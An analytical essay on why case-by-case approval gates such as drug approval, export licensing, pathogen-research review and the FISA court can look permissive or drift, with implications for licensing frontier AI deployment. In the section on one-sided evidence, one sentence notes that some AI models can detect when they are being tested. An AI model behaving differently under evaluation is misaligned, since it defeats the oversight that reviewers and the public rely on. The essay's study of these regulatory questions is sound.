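# Why case-by-case approval gates drift toward routine approval, and what this means for licensing frontier AI deployment

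## How an approval gate works and what drift would mean

An approval gate bars an activity until a reviewer permits it. Drug makers need approval to sell a new medicine, exporters to ship certain technology abroad, and energy companies to build a nuclear reactor. American agencies issue millions of such permits, according to the law professors Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl in The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*.

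Many of these gates formally require the reviewer to refuse an application unless the applicant shows that the activity is safe or falls within a narrow exception. Yet reviewers often approve most applications. Sometimes this happens because the reviewer has stopped applying the rule, but a strict reviewer will also approve nearly everything if applicants rarely file anything that would fail. Telling these situations apart requires knowing fairly exactly what happens to an application.

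### One application, from filing to appeal

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's discretionary permission, subject to court review, to do what a statute otherwise forbids. Permits are a middle option between exempting an activity and prohibiting it outright. A general permit approves a whole class of activity in advance, while a specific permit requires the applicant to give the agency the facts of one project. Specific permits call for case-by-case review, in which the reviewer judges each application on its own facts and presumes no outcome. "It's not an automatic approval," a US export official said of such review, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US has removed big barrier to space launch vehicle exports, official says* (2025). The reviewers consider the particular transaction and whether the technology could end up in a military programme.

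American drug law is a convenient place to follow an application through an approval gate, because a single section of the U.S. Code, *New drugs*, contains almost every part of one. Nobody may begin selling a new drug across state lines without an approval in effect.

The company then files an application, which must include full reports of its investigations into the drug's safety and effectiveness, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the party that wants the approval. Talks with the reviewer shape some of it long before filing. If the company makes a reasonable written request, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must meet with the company to agree on the design and size of the main trials. Once testing has begun, the FDA can depart from that agreement only with the company's written consent, or if the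 director of the reviewing division identifies a substantial scientific issue that bears on safety or effectiveness.

After a company files a drug application, the FDA has 180 days, or longer if both sides agree, to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing. It must apply the stated threshold, meaning the test set out in the written rule. For effectiveness, that threshold is "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations, though the FDA may accept one such trial plus confirmatory evidence if it judges that to be enough. Because this is a judgement, two reviewers, or the same reviewer ten years apart, can apply the same words and demand quite different amounts of proof.

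The decision need not be a plain yes or no. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, can approve an application, deny it, or return it without action, which is neither an approval nor a denial. Before denying an application, officials must tell the exporter which changes or restrictions, if any, would lead them to reconsider, under the agency's rule on *Denial of license applications*. Biber and Ruhl also describe specific permitting as a negotiation toward terms both sides can accept. A project that would have failed in its first version may pass in its second, with conditions attached, and be counted as one approval.

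A drug company can appeal a refusal or withdrawal of approval to a federal court of appeals within sixty days. The court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The same provision does not let a patient appeal an approval they think was wrong. To withdraw an approval on grounds of safety or effectiveness, the agency needs data showing that the drug is unsafe, or new evidence that undermines the original case. A more sceptical reading of the original evidence is not enough. The agency can suspend an approval immediately only if there is an imminent hazard to public health.

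### Silence, doubt and the burden of proof

The default is what happens if the reviewer does nothing or if the evidence is inconclusive. A law can set a different default for each situation.

Approval gates differ in what happens when the regulator does not respond. Under the American drug law of 1938, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. Congress changed this in 1962 to require an affirmative decision, according to the FDA's *1962 Drug Amendments*. If an overworked reviewer never opened an application, the drug could be sold under the first law but not under the second. For many service businesses in Europe, missing the deadline still in effect grants the authorisation under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), although governments may make other arrangements for overriding reasons of public interest.

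American drug regulation still uses both defaults. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a company may start testing a drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its submission, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold", an order that stops the trial. The FDA has acknowledged, in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, that this leaves reviewers little time to decide. If the agency doesn't respond, the trial can go ahead, but the company can't sell the drug until the agency approves it.

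When a reviewer is in doubt, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof, the duty to produce convincing evidence. For drug sales, the applicant bears it. The agency must refuse if the tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to tell. Under *License grant or denial*, the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations for licensing private American Earth-imaging satellites, the Secretary of Commerce must presume that the applicant will comply with the law unless the Secretary has "specific, credible evidence to the contrary". An application with little evidence is therefore refused under the drug rule and granted under the satellite rule, even if both reviewers are equally careful.

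Under a presumption of denial, the reviewer refuses unless the applicant shows why its case should be an exception. This is stricter than only placing the burden on the applicant, as in drug approval, where a company that meets the statutory test is entitled to approval. The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, who coordinate their export rules, apply a "strong presumption of denial" to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. Systems with that range but a smaller payload get "more flexible" case-by-case review, as the US government explained in the Federal Register (2021).

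### False approvals and false refusals

A reviewer who decides under uncertainty will sometimes permit an activity that fails the threshold and sometimes refuse one that meets it. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting use the statistical terms Type I and Type II errors for these mistakes. They also count the delay of a good product as a Type II error, which seems right, because a reviewer who never refuses anyone but takes six years to answer has still kept useful things from people. The terms "false approval" and "false refusal" are easier to keep straight. Given the same evidence, a reviewer who demands more proof will make fewer false approvals and more false refusals, so setting the burden of proof is, in effect, choosing in advance which error to risk when the evidence is inconclusive. Better evidence can reduce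 both errors.

Carpenter and Ting consider a factor that most earlier work on regulatory error left out, which is that firms decide what to submit, partly by guessing how the reviewer will respond. The number of false approvals can therefore rise because firms submit weaker products, even if the reviewer works exactly as before.

### Three claims about a permissive gate

Critics of a gate that approves most applications tend to conflate three claims: that approvals are frequent, that they contradict the stated threshold, and that they have become easier to get. Only the third is about drift in the strict sense, which means that the standard reviewers actually apply loosens over time. Each claim can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of data.

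Counting approvals is enough to show that they are frequent, but the result depends on what is counted and how. In its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security objected to published figures on export licences involving Chinese companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that American firms need a licence to supply. The Bureau said the totals reflected neither the restrictive conditions on approved licences nor the share of applications that officials had returned and exporters had never resubmitted.

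To show that approvals contradict the threshold, an auditor has to compare each file with the rule in force on the day of the decision and judge whether it should have passed. The auditor also has to identify the right rule. In the same document, the agency defended its record by pointing out that some well-known Chinese companies fall under review policies that are "not simply presumptions of denial". A critic who assumes a presumption of denial for every listed company would therefore judge some approvals against the wrong rule. Even the right rule may be too vague to audit against. If the only instruction is to decide case by case, with no test attached, hardly any approval could contradict it.

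Showing that a gate has drifted requires comparing decisions made at different dates on similar applications with similar evidence. A single audit, however damning, cannot show drift, because the gate may have been lax from the start. The approval rate cannot show it either, because it depends on the quality of the applications as well as the reviewer's strictness. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95 of every 100 applications meet the threshold. The reviewer approves all of those and one in five of the rest, for a total of 96. Ten years later, the reviewer approves four in five of the unfit applications, for a total of 99. An unfit application is now four times as likely to be approved, but the approval rate has risen by only three percentage points. If only 50 of every 100 applications had met the threshold, the reviewer would have approved 60 under the original standard, so the approval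 rate would have been much lower even though the reviewer was no stricter.

Applicants can also hide drift. If they notice that a gate has become easier to pass, they may file weaker applications, so the approval rate can stay flat or even fall while the standard drops.

Learning and open changes of policy can also look like drift without being drift. A reviewer who passes the tenth product of a kind more readily than the first, because the earlier nine did no harm, may be applying the same standard to more evidence. (How good that evidence is depends on how alike the products are.) The official quoted by Export Compliance Daily was describing an open change of policy. Under revised guidance on space launch exports, announced in January 2025, many applications that had been denied "would easily be approved". Identical applications would get different answers before and after that date, but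 the government announced the new standard first and practice followed. It would have been drift if reviewers had spent years approving such exports under the strict wording and the government had then rewritten the wording to match.

The cleanest test for drift would be to give today's reviewers old case files with the dates and outcomes removed, and count how many of the old refusals they would approve. If that isn't possible, a rougher test is to compare the decisions when an applicant files much the same request again years later.

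### Frontier models and the deployment gate

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) limits the term to highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It says "could" because many of the precautions it proposes have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper also concedes that this definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use. California's 2025 transparency law uses a measurable proxy. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This threshold determines which developers have duties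 under the law, but a reviewer can't use it to judge which models are safe enough to release.

A deployment gate is an approval gate for releasing or using an AI model. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill uses typical wording: "No person may deploy" an advanced AI system without first meeting the bill's requirements. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 is weaker on its face, because it asks companies to submit their models voluntarily 30 days before full release, as Burg and Worcester (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. Deployment can also be partial. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release and hosted access among the options, so a reviewer of AI models, like a reviewer of exports, can choose something between full approval and refusal.

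A development licence puts the gate earlier, before training. Anderljung and colleagues compare a deployment licence to the approval of a drug for sale, but explain why it might not suffice for models that could do large-scale harm. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers also use models internally and test them on small groups, which blurs the line between development and deployment, and some models may never go on general release. A development licence could require secure storage and a risk assessment before each training run. Aviation and nuclear power provide precedents. In the United States, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it. A nuclear developer needs both a construction permit and an operating licence, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) offers as one model for AI.

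The reviewer sees different evidence for each of the two licences. Before training there is no model to examine, so the reviewer would be judging forecasts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a developer would submit its expectations about capabilities and risks, details of its information security, and its plans for testing. At the deployment gate the reviewer can test the finished model, but by then the developer has paid for the training and wants a return on it.

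The way a model is released affects how much harm a false approval can do. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can switch it off if the approval proves mistaken, much as the FDA can withdraw a drug. Once the developer has published the model's weights (the numerical values that make the model work), other people hold copies, and withdrawing the licence will not get them back.

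## Who applies, and why approval rates mislead

Critics and officials have argued for years over the US government's approval figures for licences to export to Chinese companies on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security began the list in 1997 to warn exporters about foreign parties that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. It has since widened the grounds for listing to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The number of Chinese entries rose from 218 in 2018 to 787 at the end of 2023, according to the bureau's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls*, in which the agency presents and defends its figures.

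### Two-thirds by number, two-fifths by value

From 2018 to 2023, officials reviewed 3,934 licence applications that involved a listed party in China. They approved 2,641, or 67%, covering goods worth about $335 billion. The other 1,293, which officials denied, revoked or returned without action, were worth $545 billion, so the approval rate by value was only 38%. The average unsuccessful application was more than three times as large as the average approved one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found a similar pattern in all licensed exports to China. In the 2021 fiscal year, the Bureau approved far more applications than it denied, but the exports it denied were worth more in total.

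Measuring by value is also unreliable, because exporters estimate what they will ship over the life of a licence, generally four years, and many never ship the full amount. In August 2020 the government also extended its licence requirement for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, to foreign-made goods produced with certain American technology, which brought in a huge volume of ordinary consumer products. Applications involving listed Chinese parties rose from 5 in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021, and the 2021 applications were worth nearly $560 billion, more than 60% of the six-year total. The 38% figure therefore mostly reflects one unusual year. Because the pool of applications changed so much, neither percentage can show whether reviewers became stricter or more lenient.

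Figures for single companies avoid some of this mixing. In October 2021 a congressional committee released the Bureau's decisions on Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, covering 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021. The counts and values below come from the law firm Foley Hoag's summary of the release, *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*.

| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
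| Applications | 169 | 206 |
| Approved | 113 ($61.4 billion) | 188 ($41.9 billion) |
| Returned without action | 48 ($29.8 billion) | 17 ($1.2 billion) |
| Denied | 2 ($57 million) | 1 ($57 million) |
| Approvals as a share of all applications | 67% | 91% |
| Approvals as a share of approvals and denials | 98% | 99% |

The law firm gives 69% for Huawei, apparently because it leaves out six applications with no reported outcome. The two Huawei denials total $57,408,002 and the single SMIC denial is $57,408,000, so the Bureau probably counted one application that named both companies in both columns. If so, it denied only two applications outright in more than five months.

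The last two rows of the table differ mainly in how they treat returned applications, which account for about 29 of the 31 percentage points between the two Huawei rates. CSET found a similar but smaller effect across all licensed exports of goods, software and technology to China in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The approval rate averaged 92% or 93% excluding returned applications and 73% including them.

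Whether a returned application should count as a refusal depends on why it came back. CSET describes returns as a response to missing or late information, which would make them mostly procedural. Foley Hoag adds another likely reason, that some exporters asked for their applications back when they saw officials opposed them, which makes those returns effectively refusals. The 2018–2023 figures don't distinguish between these cases, because the Bureau reported denials, revocations and returns as one total.

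The Bureau of Industry and Security left out of that total any application that no longer included the listed company by the final submission. Officials sometimes approve a licence on the understanding that the exporter will drop that company from the deal, so in the omitted cases the gate may have kept the company out, as intended, without anyone recording a refusal.

### The critics' case and the agency's reply

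Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called it "absolutely astounding" that the Bureau had approved more than $23 billion of licences for blacklisted Chinese companies. He said it had denied only 8% of such applications. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that the licensing process for technology exports to China "approves almost all requests". CSET quotes both as examples of claims that leave out part of the data. The law firm Foley Hoag similarly wrote that applications for Huawei and SMIC were "supposedly" subject to a presumption of denial, but that the reality was "apparently just the opposite".

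The Bureau of Industry and Security's first objection is that the critics have the wrong rule. It says most listed parties do face a presumption of denial, but Huawei and SMIC have more complex policies, set in 2019 and 2020, under which officials review some items case by case. Many of the approvals in the six-year total reflect those policies. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* got this wrong, or at least simplified it, by describing both companies as subject to a presumption of denial. It also dates SMIC's listing to December 2020, some weeks after the period in the table begins, so some of the SMIC decisions may predate the listing.

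The Bureau's account is a good answer to the charge that reviewers ignored their instructions on Huawei and SMIC, but not to the criticism that the instructions themselves were too generous. It also gives no separate approval rate for the hundreds of listed companies that do face a presumption of denial, which would be the most informative number in the dispute.

The agency also argues that much of what it approved was harmless. Its examples for Huawei include exercise equipment, office furniture and touchpad sensors for tablets. For Sichuan University, which is on the list but has all its applications reviewed case by case, officials approved components for treating tumours and infectious diseases at the university's hospital. In some cases the listed company never receives the licensed goods. For instance, an American firm needs a licence to supply test equipment to a foreign factory if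 it knows the factory will use the equipment on products bound for Huawei.

The agency chose these examples, and they may not be typical. Many of the goods approved for Huawei and SMIC were in the least controlled categories, which usually need no licence for China. But nearly half of the items in those categories were semiconductors, according to Foley Hoag's account of the Bureau's 2021 release. The same category can include both chips and treadmills, and outsiders can't tell them apart because, as CSET points out, the Bureau doesn't publish application data by how sensitive the item is.

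The agency's remaining argument is that exporters generally apply only for deals that are likely to pass, which they can identify in advance because it announces a review policy when it lists a company. CSET agrees and adds that applying is slow and expensive. The average application took 79 days in the 2022 fiscal year. CSET also points to the State Department office that licenses exports of weapons and other military goods, which approved 81% of applications in the 2021 fiscal year and denied only 0.7%. Rare denials are evidently normal in export licensing, but this is limited reassurance because no one has shown that the State Department's review was strict.

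The argument from self-selection applies equally to lax and strict gates. If exporters file bolder applications because reviewers have relaxed, they are still filing what they expect to pass.

### A model of applicant selection

A small invented model shows how much applicants' choices alone can affect the approval rate. Suppose firms are considering 100 projects. Each has a chance *p* of meeting the reviewer's standard, with these chances spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reviewer approves every project that meets the standard and refuses the rest. Each firm knows its own *p*, and applying costs the same whether or not it succeeds. A firm therefore expects to gain from applying only if *p* is greater than the cost of applying divided by the value of approval.

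If that ratio is 0.6, firms file only the 40 projects whose chances lie between 0.6 and 1. Their average chance is 0.8, so the reviewer approves 32 of them, or 80%. Suppose the agency then simplifies its forms and decides faster, which lowers the ratio to 0.2. Firms now file 80 projects with an average chance of 0.6. The approval rate drops to 60%, but the reviewer approves 48 projects instead of 32.

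For any ratio *r*, firms file a share 1 − *r* of all projects and the reviewer approves (1 + *r*)/2 of those filed, so the share of all projects approved is the product, (1 − *r*²)/2. As applying becomes cheaper, *r* falls, which lowers the approval rate but raises the share of all projects approved. Anyone watching only the approval rate would conclude that the reviewer had become stricter, even though the standard had not changed.

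In the model, firms also hold back some projects that would meet the standard. On average, 50 of the 100 projects would meet it. At a ratio of 0.6, firms don't file 18 of those 50 because they think the odds of approval are too low to justify the price. At a ratio of 0.2, they hold back only 2. Each of these unfiled projects has the same effect as a false refusal, but the agency never sees it and no licensing record includes it.

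Now suppose the ratio stays at 0.6 but the standard drifts, so that the reviewer approves half of the projects that fail the stated threshold. A project with a 20% chance of meeting the threshold now has a 60% chance of approval (the original 20%, plus half of the remaining 80%), which makes it just worth filing. Firms file 80 projects instead of 40. The reviewer approves all 48 that meet the threshold and 16 of the 32 that don't. That makes 64 approvals from 80 applications, or 80%, the same rate as under the strict reviewer.

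| Reviewer | Cost ÷ value | Filed, of 100 | Approved | Approval rate | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.6 | 40 | 32 | 80% | 0 |
| Strict | 0.2 | 80 | 48 | 60% | 0 |
| Lax | 0.6 | 80 | 64 | 80% | 16 |

The approval rates match because a firm decides whether to apply by its chance of approval, whatever the reason for it. When the reviewer relaxes, firms file weaker projects until the weakest again has a 60% chance, and applicants' chances are again spread evenly between 60% and 100%. In this model the approval rate starts to rise only when the reviewer passes more than 60% of unfit projects, because by then every firm is applying. If the chances were not spread evenly, the rate would rise or fall a little as the standard slipped.

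With a strict reviewer, the model produces SMIC's 91% approval rate only if the cost ratio is about 0.83, meaning that an exporter would have to spend 83 cents on paperwork and delay for every dollar the licence was worth to it. That is hard to believe when the licences covered more than $200 million of goods on average, even allowing for profits being much smaller than sales. The cost of applying therefore cannot explain such a high rate by itself.

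Clear guidance can produce a high approval rate even when applying costs little. Suppose published policies let firms know that 60 of 100 projects have a 2% chance of approval and the other 40 have a 95% chance. If applying costs a twentieth of the value of approval, firms will file only the 40, and 95% of those will pass. The agency's point about clear guidance is therefore a better defence of a high approval rate than the length of the queue. This defence is strongest where the rule sets a technical limit, as it does for SMIC, whose applications the Bureau reviews under China-wide restrictions on making advanced chips. It is weaker for Huawei, where about a third of applications did not end in approval, so exporters were either misjudging their chances or filing applications they knew were unlikely to succeed.

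### When someone else decides what the reviewer sees

In the export system, companies apply for licences directly. In other systems, an intermediary decides which cases reach the reviewer, which can make the approval rate almost meaningless. The US government's review of research on enhanced pathogens is an extreme case.

Two studies published in 2012 showed that scientists could alter a bird flu virus so that it spread between mammals. In 2014, amid concern about such work and safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, identified 21 affected projects. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services set up a special review for such research, called P3CO ("potential pandemic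 pathogen care and oversight").

*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the procedure. An agency considering a proposal for funding first decides whether the work is "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one made more transmissible or virulent that is likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. If so, the agency refers the proposal to a departmental review group. The group applies eight criteria, including whether the benefits justify the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. Its recommendation does not bind the funding agency.

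The review group considered four projects over the life of the scheme, according to *Research Reviews*, the official record kept by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which coordinates the reviews. Two were bird flu projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 and that the 2014 pause had interrupted. In 2018 the group found both acceptable with changes, which became conditions of the funding. The other two, the only new proposals to reach the group in about seven years, were referred in 2019 and 2024. The group found the enhanced-pathogen work in each unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one.

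Even with only four cases, sources differ on the approval rate. ASPR's record implies two approvals out of four. But GAO reported that the group had found the 2019 project acceptable with additional safety measures, which would make it three out of four, and that NIH then funded a version that used other methods. Most importantly, both accounts agree that NIH did not fund the enhanced-pathogen part of the project.

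The approval rate also matters much less than the number of referrals, which was four. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The comparison is suggestive at best, because most work on a dangerous pathogen doesn't enhance it, and many of the projects ran for several years, so the annual figures overlap. Nobody has published how many proposals met the definition, which we would need to know to interpret the four referrals.

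GAO had already found that the department could not know this number either. The review group could consider only what funders chose to send, and the rules gave funders no standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people might read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as certainty. Officials at the department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention acknowledged that the wording was open to interpretation. NIH officials called it well defined, but the NIH institute that had made every referral had written extra guidance telling its own staff to err on the side of inclusion.

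The auditors also criticised the department for keeping secret who sat on the group and how it applied the criteria. Officials replied that staff had received threats and that proposals contained confidential ideas. As of December 2025, the department had not carried out the 2023 recommendations.

Researchers could also avoid the review after screening. According to GAO, when the institute's screening committee decided that a proposal needed departmental review, the researchers could go ahead with the review, modify or remove the risky part, or submit a different proposal. Few referrals could therefore mean that many researchers changed or replaced their proposals because they feared a strict review, or that the funder defined the category narrowly to spare its grantees. The public record does not distinguish between these explanations.

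### What the 2025 order changed

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced this arrangement with a much blunter one. A broader review policy had been due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), instead called for suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and for a new policy within 120 days. It defined this research as work that could have significant consequences for society and lead to any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment or changing which species it infects. Under this definition, the pathogen no longer had to be likely to cause a pandemic.

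The order also shifted the job of searching to grantees. NIH told them all to review their own research by 30 June 2025 and report anything that met the definition, and said it would accept no requests for exceptions. The agency soon suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease. An NIH official flagged another 172 for possible suspension.

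The definitions behind the 40 suspensions and the four referrals differ too much to show that P3CO missed nine cases in ten. A tuberculosis study can fall under the order without coming close to meeting the old test. The comparison does show how much the number of cases depends on the definition and on who has to look for them, before any reviewer forms an opinion.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the permanent replacement, came more than a year later, in July 2026. It bans federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research. A single independent body must review any proposal that might meet the definition of such research, and may recommend only those that do not. Lead researchers must state in writing whether their proposals might meet it. The policy also explains what "potential" means, which P3CO never did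 for "reasonably anticipated". Experts must expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and a result that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

A researcher who is unsure how to answer has a reason to say "yes", because deliberately filing a false "no" can mean losing up to five years of federal funding, while an unnecessary "yes" leads to paperwork and a review that should take about 90 days. Some researchers will probably send in harmless projects to be safe. If they do, the new body will approve a larger share of projects than an equally strict body that saw only the hard cases. ASPR has not yet posted any reviews under the policy.

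### Better measures than the approval rate

The easiest improvement is to publish every outcome separately, including approvals with conditions, denials, returns, withdrawals and applications that dropped the contentious part. For exports, the Bureau would also need to split the figures by the review policy that applied and by the sensitivity of the goods. GAO recommended similar reporting for pathogen research, including the results of risk reviews and the total number of higher-risk projects that agencies support. Some health officials told GAO they would be willing to publish how many proposals the agencies had turned down because of risk.

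The final approval rate depends on what happened to returned applications. Of the 163 Huawei applications with a known outcome, the Bureau approved 113 and returned 48. If exporters later re-filed all 48 and got their licences, the final approval rate was 99%. If they gave up on all 48, it was 69%. The Bureau could find the actual rate by using its own case numbers to match returned applications with later filings.

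Someone has to sample the cases that never reach the reviewer to learn about them. Under the 2026 pathogen policy, the independent body may randomly audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers say that their work raises no concern. In an invented example, researchers file 1,000 such statements, and the body checks 250 at random and finds 5 that are wrong. About 20 of the 1,000 are then probably wrong, which no one could estimate from the number of approvals. However, the policy sets a maximum for these audits but no minimum, so the body could check none.

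Approvals also need auditing. In the model above, the strict and the lax reviewer both approve 80% of applications, but an auditor who re-examined a sample of approved files would find no unfit projects under the strict reviewer and one in four under the lax one. Repeating the audit every few years would also reveal drift.

Export files are confidential by law, so outside researchers can't do this work, but Congress could do at least part of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives protected licensing information to the chair or senior opposition member of the responsible committee on request, which is how the Huawei and SMIC figures became public. So far the committee's requests have produced totals. The committee would learn more by comparing a random sample of a hundred approved files with the policy in force on the day each was approved.

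## One-sided evidence and the errors reviewers are blamed for

In the model of applicant selection, each firm took its chance of approval as given. Real applicants can improve their chances by doing more research before they file, and they usually choose which tests to run and when to stop. A reviewer can therefore apply a strict threshold without exception and still approve almost every application, because applicants wait to file until their evidence meets the threshold.

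### When the applicant decides when to stop testing

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani 2019) works out the consequences in a model with an applicant and a reviewer. A product is either safe or unsafe, and both start with the same estimate of the chance that it is safe. The applicant pays for research and both see every result, so they continue to agree as good results raise the estimate and bad results lower it. The applicant gains the same amount from approval whether or not the product is safe, while the reviewer gains from approving a safe product and loses from approving an unsafe one.

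In the simplest version, the applicant can file only once, and the reviewer must answer yes or no. The reviewer says yes if the expected benefit at least equals the expected harm. Suppose one false approval does 19 times as much harm as one correct approval does good. Expected benefit and harm are then equal at a 95% chance of safety, because 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19. The applicant gains nothing by waiting for 97%, so it files as soon as its results bring the chance to 95%. If the results are bad enough, it gives up without filing. The reviewer therefore approves every application it receives.

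Suppose 100 products each start with a 50% chance of being safe and research costs nothing. Applicants then give up only on products they know to be unsafe. Honest research can raise or lower the estimated chance that any one product is safe, but the average across all 100 has to stay at 50%. If a share *a* of the products reaches 95% and the rest fall to zero, then 0.95*a* = 0.50, so *a* is about 53%. The reviewer approves all 50 safe products and between two and three unsafe ones, so 5% of the approved products are unsafe.

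However it designs its trials, a truthful applicant can't get more than 53% of its products approved. At least 95% of the approved products must be safe on average, and only 50 products are safe. So the threshold restrains applicants even though the reviewer never refuses anyone.

The 50 correct approvals bring the public 50 units of benefit, and the 2.63 false approvals do 19 units of harm each, or 50 in total. The public therefore ends up no better off than if the reviewer had refused everything, and the applicants keep all the gains. If testing had continued until the answers were certain, the reviewer would have approved the 50 safe products and none of the others.

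When research costs money, applicants give up earlier. Suppose they abandon a product once its chance of safety falls to 20%. The share that reaches 95% is then (0.50 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 40 out of every 100. Of those 40, 38 are safe. Applicants abandon the other 60, including 12 safe ones, and the reviewer never hears of them.

Henry and Ottaviani also consider reviewers with more power. A reviewer who can keep asking for more evidence will hold out for more than 95%, because the applicant pays for the extra research. Applicants respond by giving up sooner. Both sides do better if the reviewer commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard, which keeps more applicants testing. They compare this arrangement to American drug approval after 1962, when the FDA gained the power to set standards for each stage of testing.

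The model's most unexpected result is that when research is expensive enough, society does best with the weakest reviewer, who can only answer yes or no. A stronger reviewer demands too much because it ignores the applicant's costs and profits. In this model, then, a gate that refuses nobody might still be too strict.

In a 2017 extension summarised by Henry and Ottaviani, McClellan lets the reviewer change the standard as results come in. The best plan is to keep the standard fixed while results are good enough, then lower it gradually when the applicant would otherwise quit, though never below the break-even point. Products with disappointing results therefore face an easier test than products with good ones. An outsider could mistake this for drift, although the reviewer planned it from the start.

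### Results the reviewer never sees

The 53% limit holds only if applicants report everything. If a test passes every safe product and one unsafe product in 20, a product that began with a 50% chance of being safe has about a 95% chance of being safe after passing once. But if the applicant can run the test up to five times and report only a pass, an unsafe product has a 23% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95⁵, if the runs are independent). The true chance that a passing product is safe is then only 82%, while the reviewer still believes it is 95%.

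People do take such opportunities, at least in the laboratory. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, experimental participants playing a researcher could use private information to choose a favourable sample. They did this largely as the theory predicted, and they benefited. The behaviour of the participants who evaluated the results departed significantly from the theory.

Drug companies must file full reports with the FDA, which helps guard against one-sided evidence. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues traced 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The agency's reviewers, who had seen all the trials, judged 51% positive, whereas 94% appeared positive in the journals. Full reporting is a weaker safeguard if the product can detect that it is being tested, as some AI models can.

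### A court that normally hears one side

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and normally only the government appears before the court. The target of an ordinary criminal wiretap may be able to challenge it later in court, but this court's orders have generally not faced such challenges.

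In 2025 the government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and the court approved surveillance in all of them, according to the Department of Justice (2026). It modified the proposed orders in only eight. These figures are weak evidence of a rubber stamp because they cover only final applications, and most of the review happens earlier. The government normally has to submit a draft at least a week before it wants a decision, and it can change or drop the draft after hearing the court's concerns.

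The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts includes that earlier stage in its counts. The table covers applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 308 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |
| Undecided at the end of the year | 1 | 0 |

By this count, the court changed or refused at least part of 39% of the applications in 2025, up from 26% in 2024. A modification might shorten the surveillance or add a reporting duty. In a partial denial, the court might approve some targets and reject others. These figures miss some of the court's influence, because the office does not count a case as modified if the government only added facts to its application after the court's questions. The court refused only three applications outright in the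 two years.

Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the process in letters to the Senate. A staff lawyer reads the draft, often telephones the government's lawyers with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge then indicates the likely decision, and the government can add information, accept limits, ask for a hearing or drop the request. Over three months in 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters, though Walton acknowledged that deciding which changes counted was partly subjective. He also noted that judges had refused only 5 of 13,593 ordinary criminal wiretap applications between 2008 and 2012.

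This is close to what Henry and Ottaviani's model predicts. The applicant learns what the reviewer wants and keeps adding evidence until the application passes. But the judges can ask only about gaps they notice, and they depend on the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to disclose facts that weaken its own case.

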